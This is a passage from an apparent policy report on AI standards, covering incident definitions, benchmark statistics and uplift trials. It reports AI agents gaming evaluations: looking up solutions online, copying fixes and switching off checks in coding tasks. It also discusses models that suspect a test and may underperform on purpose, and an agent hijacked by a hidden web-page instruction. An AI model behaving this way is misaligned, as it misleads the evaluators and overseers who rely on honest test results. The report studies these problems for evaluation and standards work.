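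ISO 14001, which applies the management-system pattern to the environment, gives a closer test because cutting pollution is part of its purpose. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, analysed more than 3,000 American facilities classed as major polluters under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers allowed for past emissions, past compliance and the fact that facilities choose whether to join. Barla (2007), in *ISO 14001 Certification and Environmental Performance in Quebec's Pulp and Paper Industry*, used a smaller but more detailed dataset of monthly discharges from 37 plants between 1997 and 2003. Certification did not reduce suspended solids or the volume of waste water, but the amount of oxygen that the waste uses up as it decays fell for a time after adoption.

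One likely reason for such mixed results is that some companies adopt a standard only on paper. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) examined nine certified organisations in Canada and found that much of the compliance was ceremonial, with documentation that satisfied auditors but had little connection with daily work. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed certified suppliers in China and found that they put the standard into practice more fully when customers monitored and could penalise them.

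These studies suggest that a management standard may help modestly, and more so when an outsider monitors the company. That is enough to justify an activity requirement of moderate cost. It is less clear whether AI companies would see even that benefit. Factories have minor accidents often enough for managers to learn from them, while the gravest harms feared from AI have few precedents or none. A paper mill also changes its process far less often than a developer changes its model. However, software logs its own behaviour, so a serious AI company could learn faster than a mill.

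The biggest difference is that AI has no data comparable to the injury and discharge figures used in the California and Quebec studies. Those figures were available because public authorities had long defined injuries and discharges and required firms to report them. Without similar data, nobody could repeat these studies on ISO/IEC 42001 today, even if a thousand companies agreed to take part.

### Three meanings of "incident"

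Building such a series starts with agreeing what to count, and official documents currently use at least three definitions.

The European draft uses the AI Act's harm-based definition of a "serious incident". An AI system must have directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

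The usual American definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or computer systems. It also covers violations of law or of security policies.

The third definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. An "SI control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. If a hostile web page tricked the agent into acting, the action counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable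 or imminent risk of one.

Four invented cases show how little these definitions overlap.

| Event | Serious incident (EU) | Cybersecurity incident (US) | SI control incident (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction on a web page makes an agent send out customers' records | Possibly, as a breach of privacy rights | Yes | No |
| During a test, an agent breaks a rule against connecting to outside systems, and nobody is harmed | No | Yes, if the rule is a security policy | Yes, if significant |
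| A medical system recommends a wrong dose and the patient dies | Yes | No | No |
| Recruitment software unlawfully marks down returning mothers | Yes | No | No |

The same four events count as two or three incidents under one definition, two under another, and one under a third. Each definition suits a different purpose. A laboratory that trains agents needs a list of barred network connections, for example, but a medical regulator has little use for one. Readers can't interpret a headline such as "AI incidents doubled this year" unless they know which definition it uses. Totals that combine counts from several definitions would miss some events and count others twice.

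Even the agencies that wrote the newest definition describe it inconsistently. NSA's announcement (2026) says control incidents involve "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Under the document itself, an incident occurs when a system exceeds the operator's limits, even if this affects no outside party. The second event in the table would count under the document's definition but perhaps not under NSA's summary. Much also depends on how organisations interpret "significant". NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, so for now two companies may rate the same incident differently. The agencies list severity scoring among the areas for future work.

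### Guidance on monitoring and reporting

The *Key Practices* are a guideline of ten voluntary practices, intended mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The last stage covers dealing with affected parties, notifying the government and publishing information. Beside individual recommendations, the agencies cite the relevant item of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security. A company that already organises its security work around the framework can therefore add AI agents to its existing programme.

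The guidance came out before the broader work on AI incidents was very far along. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop for more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, and it published an account of the workshop, IR 8621, in November. According to NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the remaining work includes collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and settling who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users. These are rather basic matters. If a hospital's agent goes wrong, the hospital may hold the patient's record, a software firm the agent's logs and the developer the model, so none of them can explain the event alone.

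NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its guide to handling cybersecurity incidents, first published in 2004. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, notes that an AI system may be the target of an attack, which fits the guide's working definition, but may also be an attacker's tool, for example to write more convincing phishing messages. *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides from the same workshop, divides the work into updating the security guidance for attacks on AI and writing recommendations for misuse and malfunction, the latter with an emphasis on national security and public safety. The division is sensible, but discrimination by recruitment software seems to fall outside both parts.

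*AI Incident Response* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, classifies types of incident, assigns roles and supplies step-by-step response plans ("playbooks").

NIST AI 800-4 describes current practices and difficulties in monitoring after release, drawing on practitioner workshops and a systematic literature review, according to NIST. Such a survey is useful before anyone writes a test method. The European draft already makes monitoring compulsory for as long as a system is in use, but the provider designs the monitoring and defines what counts as a breach. If only the customer can see how the system behaves, the provider must include suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where the risk warrants them. At present, the evidence supports no more than a requirement to monitor, because nobody has shown that one monitoring method catches more failures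 than another across different products.

### How much of incident reporting can be fixed

Incident reporting can be specified more precisely than risk management, because a deadline or a form does not depend on any theory of what makes AI safe. The European draft allows two days for reporting incidents involving critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for everything else, and a provider may send an incomplete report first. The EU code sets the same three deadlines for general-purpose models and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model.

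Even here, the draft's reporting clause does not state which event starts the reporting period. The AI Act counts from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider should therefore record that date, or nobody will be able to tell whether its report was late.

Incident reporting forms also need testing. CISA has collected reports of cyberattacks for years and was still revising its form in November 2026 to remove duplicate questions, improve accuracy and help analysts spot attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). Analysts can make such links only if victims describe the same thing in the same way.

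Before a standards body makes a definition compulsory, it could find out cheaply whether people apply it alike. Suppose two companies each classify the same 100 written cases. Each calls 30 of them incidents, and the two agree on 80 cases, which sounds respectable. If each had labelled 30 cases at random, they would agree on 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%, by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes the luck:

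κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.52 is middling. In this example, each company counts 30 cases as incidents, but only 20 of those cases are the same. A regulator who saw only the totals would miss the disagreement. A committee could run this exercise in a few weeks, rewrite the clauses that caused the disagreements and try again.

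To make incident rates useful, a reporting form should also record how much the system was used. Ten incidents in a million hours of an agent's work are a much better record than ten in a thousand hours. Once companies apply a definition of an incident consistently, a standard could reasonably fix that definition, the form's fields, the measure of use and the reporting deadline. Together, these make a method requirement.

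Setting a maximum number of incidents would be a mistake for now. Companies find most of their own incidents, and a company that monitors more carefully will find more, so a cap would punish careful monitoring and reward keeping few logs. For the same reason, it is hard to judge these standards by their early results, since reported incidents will probably rise in the first year of a new rule that works.

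## How far can automated tests of what a model can do be specified?

Incident reports come too late for a buyer choosing a model or a developer deciding whether to release one. Both usually turn first to an automated benchmark, which software runs and scores without human graders. Such benchmarks are cheap and fast, and a set of questions with an answer key already looks like part of a test method. The rest is harder to write because it covers every step between the question and the claim someone bases on the score.

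### The NIST draft, stage by stage

The main official guide is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It still seems to be a draft, since NIST's list of updates from its AI centre showed no final version in early December. The guide is voluntary and contains nine practices in three stages.

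Suppose a tax office wants a model to help its staff answer callers' questions, and plans to compare several models on 300 multiple-choice questions from accountancy exams.

In the first stage, the office writes down what it wants to measure and how it will use the result, then looks for a benchmark that fits. It should record whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or is only a stand-in for it. The exam questions are a stand-in, because callers' questions rarely come with four answers to choose from. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that benchmarks work best where tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Tax questions are structured and verifiable, but their correct answers can change whenever the rules do.

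The second stage covers designing the procedure, writing the code, running the test and finding the bugs. The office has to decide how to word the prompt, how long the model may reason, how often to repeat each question and whether to allow internet access. NIST gives four aims for these choices: making models comparable, resembling real use, controlling costs and getting good performance out of the model. These aims often conflict. Using the same prompt for every model makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse.

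In the third stage, the office works out how uncertain the score is, shares its settings and data, and words its claims carefully. To qualify a claim in the way NIST has in mind, it could write "This model answered 70% of these exam questions correctly, give or take 5 points" instead of "This model knows tax law."

Almost all of this would be an activity requirement if it were mandatory. The office would have to define, document and report, but NIST doesn't prescribe a prompt, a number of questions or a number of runs. Two competent laboratories could follow all nine practices and still publish different scores for the same model. NIST also asked commenters which practices were established and which were only emerging, a sensible question before anyone turns them into rules.

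In their comments, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and 17 other civil-society groups asked for civil-rights principles to be made explicit requirements and for benchmarks in particular fields such as housing and lending. The second request follows from NIST's first stage, since a lender can learn very little about how a model treats loan applicants from a general reasoning test. But somebody would have to build those benchmarks and keep them up to date.

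### The international network's version

A second guide, *Best Practice*, appeared in July 2026 from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It follows the NIST draft closely but is narrower. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as the network's first best-practice document and reports that members completed it around a meeting in Seoul.

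| | NIST AI 800-2 | The network's document |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Draft | Complete |
| Intended readers | Developers, deployers and outside evaluators | Outside evaluators |
| AI agents | Covered | Left mostly to other guides, including NIST's |
| Getting the best from a model | One of four design aims | A section of its own, with suggested ways to divide the data |
| Analysis and reporting | A full stage | Interpretation left out; brief advice on uncertainty and records |

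The two are not independent. The American centre hosted the December 2025 meeting at which the network reached its preliminary consensus, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the result as reflecting many of the centre's efforts. Their agreement shows that ten governments' institutes find the same list of practices acceptable, which is of some use to a standards committee, but it isn't evidence that the practices work.

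The network is more open than most such bodies about what it doesn't know. It hasn't settled whether a cheaper version of a test is still good practice, or which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. Small evaluators will need those answers before almost anything else in the document.

### How far off a score can be

A standard could specify the statistics more precisely than any other part of benchmarking. Suppose a model answers 210 of the tax office's 300 questions correctly, or 70%. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 300), or about 2.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the score is 70%, plus or minus about 5 points.

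Whether that is the right interval depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on exactly these 300 questions, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of questions like them. The tax office needs to know generalised accuracy, because its callers will ask questions that are not in the benchmark.

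Chance enters in two ways. The model may answer the same question differently on another run, and the exam writers might have picked different questions. Write p for the model's probability of getting a given question right. Let σ_w² be the average of p(1 − p), which measures inconsistency within questions, and σ_b² the variance of p between questions. With n questions and k runs of each, the squared standard errors are:

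Benchmark accuracy: σ_w² ÷ nk

Generalised accuracy: σ_b² ÷ n + σ_w² ÷ nk

Now suppose the model always gets 180 of the questions right, always gets 60 wrong, and gets the other 60 right half the time. Its average is still 70%, σ_w² is 0.05 and σ_b² is 0.16.

| Runs of each question | 95% interval for these 300 questions | 95% interval for questions like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.5 points | ±5.2 points |
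| 10 | ±0.8 points | ±4.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±0.1 points | ±4.5 points |

The office can run the exam a thousand times and learn almost exactly how the model does on it, but hardly anything more about how the model does on other tax questions. It can learn that only by using more questions, and halving the ±5.2 margin takes about 1,200 questions.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows the same pattern in real results from 22 language models on three well-known benchmarks. The usual formula gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy and about right for generalised accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions. A company can therefore truthfully say that its model beats a rival's on a benchmark and still have only weak evidence that it is better at the subject.

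AI 800-3 also makes a case for a technique called a generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM, which is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, which is set at 0. Its chance falls to 27% at a difficulty of 2 and rises to 95% at −2. The technique is called "mixed" because it treats the AI models as the specific ones being studied and the questions as a random sample from a larger population. The analyst estimates how difficulty is distributed, then calculates generalised accuracy by averaging a model's chance of success over the whole distribution, including questions that nobody has written yet.

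The technique gives a narrower interval from the same data but requires extra assumptions, for instance that difficulties follow a bell curve. If the assumptions are badly wrong, the extra precision is spurious. NIST points out that the technique, unlike a plain average, offers some ways to check its assumptions.

A GLMM can also reveal patterns that an average hides. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, chemistry was the hardest subject for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. On two logic and reading tasks from another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83%. The models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong on one task, which had word problems about simple tables, but varied more between right and wrong answers to the same question on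 the other, which asked whether arguments were valid.

Some researchers already work this way. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares six versions of Google's Gemini with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) that lets difficulty vary across 428 items. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a term for each prompt, because repeated runs of the same prompt are related, and treating them as independent would overstate the evidence.

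A leaderboard of 22 models has 231 pairs to compare, so even if all the models were equally good, testing each pair separately at the usual 5% level would produce about a dozen "significant" differences. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a free tool, evalstats, that widens the confidence intervals to allow for this and marks statistical ties. It needs only a spreadsheet and four lines of code, so evaluators have little reason to leave the intervals out.

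None of these methods can correct for a bad choice of questions. The exam writers didn't draw the 300 questions at random from a list of everything taxpayers ask. If they avoided the messy cases that lead people to call, the formula puts a margin of ±5 around the wrong score.

### Two agents with the same score

An average score also doesn't show how a model fails, which matters more for agents because they act on their mistakes. Two hypothetical agents could both average 70% on 100 tasks, one by always succeeding at the same 70 and failing at the rest, the other by having a 70% chance at each task. Over five runs, the first would get the same 70 tasks right every time, but the second would get only about 17 right all five times, since 0.7⁵ is about 0.17. An employer could keep the first agent away from the 30 tasks it can't do, but this wouldn't work for the second, which could fail at any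 task.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to treat reliability as central. It reports more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, generally with five runs of each task, scored on 12 measures of reliability. The measures fall under four headings: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do.

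Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. Agents often coped well with a crashed service or a malformed reply, but made mistakes when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most could not distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would get wrong. The Princeton researchers call their findings preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks, and the models are now at least a year old, so the current gap between accuracy and reliability is unknown. Their claim that reliability is independent of capability is also somewhat overstated, because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has little room to be inconsistent.

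The Princeton University researchers' case for repeated runs doesn't depend on any of that. They want repetition made a basic part of the procedure, while NIST's draft lists the number of runs per question as a setting to trade off against cost. For agents the researchers are surely right, because a single run cannot distinguish the two agents above. They also want evaluators to report the worst outcomes alongside the average, because an agent that occasionally deletes a database is more dangerous than one that occasionally gets a date format wrong.

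The comment also warns about errors in answer keys. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had grading errors, so an agent that was confident in a correct answer could look overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified grading, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. An error in the key may lower a model's accuracy by only about a point, but it can distort subtler measures such as this one more.

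### Weak definitions and leaked answers

Repeating a test and reporting good uncertainty intervals do not help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. The broadest evidence on this is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Twenty-nine experts examined how each benchmark defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks and scored the answers. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and many were meant to measure loosely defined qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". The network's checklist, which calls for a precise definition, a stated scope and separately measured parts, closely resembles the review's recommendations.

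The review is good evidence that benchmark builders skip steps, but weaker evidence of how wrong the scores are, because the reviewers judged the benchmarks' design and did not check scores against performance in real work. Such checks are rare, though a tax office would want to see them most.

Leaked questions are a separate problem, because models learn from web text, which can include public benchmarks. To measure the effect, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and models better able to reproduce the old set tended to drop more. The strongest models of the time showed little sign of the problem.

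Agents have since made leakage easier because they can look up the answer during the test. NIST searched records of its own tests and found models fetching walkthroughs for hacking challenges, copying fixes from newer versions of the software they were supposed to repair, and switching off the checks in coding tasks. It separates "solution contamination", where the model finds the answer, from "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the scoring. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, NIST found three cases of GPT-5 using an online solution, one of OpenAI's o3 doing so, and none among the other models tested. These numbers are small, but each challenge is worth 2.5 percentage points in a single run, and a model that searches well would gain most.

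The obvious defence is to hide the questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes sealed tests with a bank of questions that the organisers keep renewing and publish only after a delay. NIST has started a similar programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which it set out in a road map dated 24 July (NIST, 2026). Data providers each submit an unpublished dataset with a meaningful task, and model providers submit models for NIST to test on all the datasets. NIST will publish the scores with measures of uncertainty.

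The programme opened with three tests and results from one model. It is meant to grow in four phases to hundreds of tasks, with no fixed dates. The first three tests concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, so the programme has little to do with safety so far. NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, which is reasonable given that there are only three datasets.

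Hiding test data also hides mistakes in the test, a drawback that deserves more attention than it gets. The network advises evaluators to read test items themselves where they can, and outsiders can find faults like those in τ-bench only if they can see the tasks. Publishing retired questions after a year or two, as the sealed-test proposal would, seems a reasonable compromise, although a fault may be found only after many people have relied on the scores.

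### Would another laboratory get the same score?

Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to perform at its best. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran seven models against two simulated networks with different allowances of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no change to the models and no particular skill required from the tester.

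A standard could fix the allowance at 10 million tokens. Laboratories' results would then agree more closely, but they would understate what a patient attacker could achieve. The standard could instead tell each laboratory to get the best performance it can from the model, but the score would then partly measure the laboratory's skill and budget. The International Network's answer is to keep the scoring constant in every case and let prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what a model is capable of. This implies that a buyer comparing products and a government assessing a danger need different procedures, which seems right, and a standard would have to say which of the two it is for.

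Elicitation can also inflate a score. If testers try 50 prompts and report the best score on the same questions they used to compare them, some of the gain is luck. The network therefore recommends three separate sets of questions: two to five questions for initial exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% for the final score. It lists failing to separate the tuning and final sets among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

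The rule is sound but makes the final score less precise. With the tax office's 300 questions, it leaves 60 to 90 for the final test, which widens the interval on a score of 70% from ±5 points to between ±9 and ±12. The network adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. A standard would do better to set the precision required of the final score first, then use the remaining questions for tuning.

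Scores can differ even with identical prompts. The company that hosts a model may run a compressed version or allow less text, and answers can vary even when the tester has turned off deliberate randomness, because the provider processes many users' requests together. The network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This will catch a broken set-up, but it may also bias laboratories towards the developer's figure, since people look hardest for errors when a result surprises them.

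Joint exercises between governments should show how large these differences are, but most had other aims. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published results from their joint pre-release testing of OpenAI's o1 model. They ran complementary tests and did not try to repeat each other's. On 40 public hacking challenges, the American institute found that o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best earlier model it had tried. That is a gap of four challenges, and the 45% has a margin of error of about 15 points as an estimate for hacking challenges in general.

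A later exercise, led by Singapore, tested two open models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime and other harms. Both people and a language model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language, and so did the automatic grader's agreement with human reviewers. That variation is a warning for anyone who plans to write an automatic grader into a standard, but the exercise did not compare results between laboratories.

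No government exercise seems to have published the spread of scores that an interlaboratory study would give. Until someone runs such a study, a committee has no figure for s_R, the reproducibility standard deviation, to put in a standard. The network could run one on an open model within months, since it already has ten members, a shared document and free testing software.

### Models that suspect a test

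The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models now often suspect they are being tested. This is unsurprising, because a neat puzzle with an answer key doesn't look much like ordinary work. A benchmark is supposed to sample what a model would do in use, but if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the benchmark samples that behaviour instead.

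A model that detects it is taking a capability test may try harder, but it still can't solve problems beyond its ability. It could, however, deliberately underperform. A high score obtained without cheating therefore remains good evidence that the model can do the task, while a low score becomes weaker evidence that it can't. This is a problem for safety testing, where the reassuring result is usually a low score.

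The network asks evaluators to report any statement by a model that it suspects it is being tested, and to discuss how that suspicion might affect validity. It adds that the absence of such statements does not show that the model had no suspicion, and that measuring unstated suspicion is still an open research question. Comparing the runs in which a model stated a suspicion with the rest would mislead, because the more artificial tasks may also be harder. A better experiment would run the same tasks with and without the cues that suggest a test, assigned at random, and compare the scores. If removing the cues raised a score from 60% to 70%, the original test would have understated the model's ability by at least 10 points. If the score did not change, that would be reassuring only about the cues that were removed.

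### What a standard could fix now

Standards writers have so far mostly described a process for testing rather than specific tests. NIST's *Outline* for an early standards text on testing put specific methods in an appendix, partly because of their "lack of maturity". NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, gives each organisation a four-stage process for designing its own assessment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and, as the International Network notes, requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These mean roughly that the result is not caused by a quirk of the set-up, that it carries over to real use, and that others can repeat it. But there are no agreed ways to show any of the three, so a company will mostly have to make its own argument that its evaluations meet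 them.

The evidence supports only an activity requirement for choosing a benchmark, eliciting performance and checking transcripts for cheating. Evaluators know these steps matter, but the right way to do them still varies with the model and the purpose.

Reporting is different, because the arithmetic is well established. A method requirement could read like this (the wording is invented):

> The report shall state the model version, provider and settings; the number of questions and the number of runs of each; and whether the score refers only to these questions or to a wider population. It shall give a 95% interval, calculated with the Annex A formula for that case, and the result of every run of every question.

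Two analysts with the same results would get the same interval, and an outsider could check it in minutes. If the questions are secret, the evaluator can still release the results under code numbers. Claims about agents would also need a minimum number of runs. Five is a reasonable provisional minimum, mainly because the Princeton group has shown that it is feasible.

Standards bodies should wait for the interlaboratory study before setting a method requirement for a whole benchmark, with fixed questions, prompts and software. They should wait longer to set minimum or maximum scores, because for most benchmarks nobody has shown that a given score separates acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.

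The reporting rule has one large gap, because a developer can run 20 benchmarks and publish only the five that make its model look good, with a correctly calculated interval around each score. Medical researchers faced the same problem in drug trials and responded with preregistration, which means recording the plan before collecting the data. The network's glossary already describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations. A standard could require the evaluator to file a dated list of planned tests with somebody outside the company, and to account for every test on it when the results are published.

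## Can a standard say when a model is too dangerous to release?

A benchmark score, even with a well-calculated uncertainty interval, is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Setting a limit on dangerous models also requires a measurement of how much a model adds to some danger and a judgement about how much added danger people should accept. An experiment can provide the measurement, but the judgement depends on what else the model is good for, who would get hurt and whether they had any say.

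Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack and 1% succeed. A new model doubles the success rate to 2%, which means about one extra successful attack a year. The measured effect is the same whether the attack takes a shop's website offline for an afternoon or kills thousands of people, but hardly anyone would keep a useful model off the market to prevent the first, while most people would to prevent the second.

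### How an uplift trial works

The first question depends on uplift, because a model that repeats what a search engine already offers adds little danger. The usual way to measure uplift comes from medicine. Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets the model, and the control group gets ordinary tools, usually the internet with AI services blocked. Both attempt a proxy task, which is a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. Since only chance decided who got the model, a difference too large to be luck must come from access to the model. If 20% succeed with the model and 10% without, the risk ratio is 2.

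Each part of this design is harder with AI than with a drug. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run such trials. Most of the difficulties they described concern what the result means.

- Nobody can recruit real attackers, so students or professionals take their place, with different motives and less at stake.
- A trial covers one route to the harm. Finding no uplift on that route leaves all the others open.
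- Participants know whether they have the model, so their expectations may affect how hard they try.
- People in the control group can cheat. A patient who doesn't get the trial drug can rarely find it elsewhere, but a chatbot is a few clicks away.

The choice of control tools deserves more attention than it usually gets, because each new model may look harmless if the control group can use last year's models. If five releases each raise success by 20% over the previous one, together they multiply it by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, yet each would pass a rule that allowed a 50% increase over existing tools. One of the practitioners called this a "boiling frog" problem. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, avoided it by comparing help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline like this is better for a limit, although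 a realistic control group gets harder to arrange every year.

NIST has started to write guidance on evaluating uplift. It opened the initial public draft of SP 2400-801 for comment on 24 November, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The subject is wider than weapons, since the agency's AI centre also lists studies of productivity uplift among its measurement work. NIST has also pointed out that many evaluations lack a relevant human or other non-AI baseline, which a control group supplies. The draft is voluntary guidance, so even its final version will recommend practices without setting a permitted amount of uplift.

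Such guidance probably has to settle much of what the practitioners ask for. They want shared libraries of tasks, agreed conventions for control groups, and developers who keep one version of a model available until a trial ends. Some suggested an "amnesty" after the last session, when participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay. Most of these could become method requirements fairly soon, because they concern how to run a trial and don't require anyone to agree on what counts as dangerous.

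### How many people a trial needs

Most trials have been too small to support a limit. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

Suppose the success rate is p₁ without the model and p₂ with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

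n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or 196 people per group. Detecting a doubling from a lower starting rate takes many more people.

| Success without the model | Success with it | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 196 |
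| 5% | 10% | 431 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,313 |

A trial of median size, with 110 participants split into two groups of 55, could reliably detect an increase from a 10% success rate only if the model roughly tripled that rate.

A rule that passes a model if the trial finds "no significant uplift" would reward small trials. With ten people per group, a trial would miss a real doubling of the success rate, from 10% to 20%, more than nine times in ten. The rule should instead require the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift to lie below the limit. A small trial with a wide interval would then fail, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger one. If the limit were a doubling and the control group's success rate were 10%, a model that provided no uplift would need a trial with about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing.

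### What the trials found

Four trials published in 2025 and 2026 show how far results can differ. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested programmers working on software they knew well. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) tested physics students.

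| Trial | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 5.2% finished the main sequence with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 developers | 246 real programming tasks | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 students | Two physics lessons | Learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor |

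The two biology trials used models of about the same age but produced nearly opposite results, most likely because they used different proxy tasks. A model can answer a written problem almost by itself, and Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. In a laboratory, somebody still has to do the work by hand, and both of Hong's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A developer could therefore choose the laboratory task to get a reassuring result, while a rival could choose the written test to alarm people. The laboratory trial is closer to the real danger, but it left out obtaining materials and setting up the facility.

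Hong and colleagues ran the more rigorous trial. They registered their plan in advance, used an independent statistician to assign participants, and kept the people who judged the results from knowing who had used a model. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than how well a public product would refuse. Only four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional AI use. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

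The main result still gives almost no information about where to set a limit. Four people finished in one group and five in the other. The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with models cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Both the researchers and the panel badly overestimated the novices. This is a reason to worry about setting limits by asking experts, which is what people usually propose when data are missing.

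People who had the models did do better on less demanding measures. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers afterwards added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, which estimated the effect on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may well give a modest benefit. But a standard would have to specify in advance which measure counts, because with this many to choose from, somebody will pick the one that gives the result they want. The researchers also lowered the pass mark for one task after the sessions had ended. They did so properly, before they knew who was in which group, but the change shows how hard it is to choose a sensible pass mark even for a task in one's own laboratory.

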